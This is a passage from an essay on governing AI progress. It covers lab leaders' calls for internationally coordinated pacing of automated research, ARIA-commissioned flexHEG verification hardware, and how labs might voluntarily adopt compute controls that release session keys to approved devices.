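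The call for international coordination to pace automated research has senior support. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* (Fist and Khan) reports that both companies' official accounts posted messages in support, and that the number of signatories later passed 1,300. In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for slower improvement in what AI models can do.

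The signatories don't agree on what to build. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

The clearest official backing for verification hardware itself seems to come from Britain, where ARIA commissioned the flexHEG designs. The commission supports research but does not commit anyone to installing the hardware.

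Schulman's suggestion would remove the largest difference between controls and encryption. Laboratories are among the biggest buyers of accelerators, and one that wanted to prove its own restraint would willingly buy a control. It could ask vendors for ports that give session keys to a device it has approved, or make such ports a condition of a large order. Google was in a similar position when it designed PSP for its own servers.
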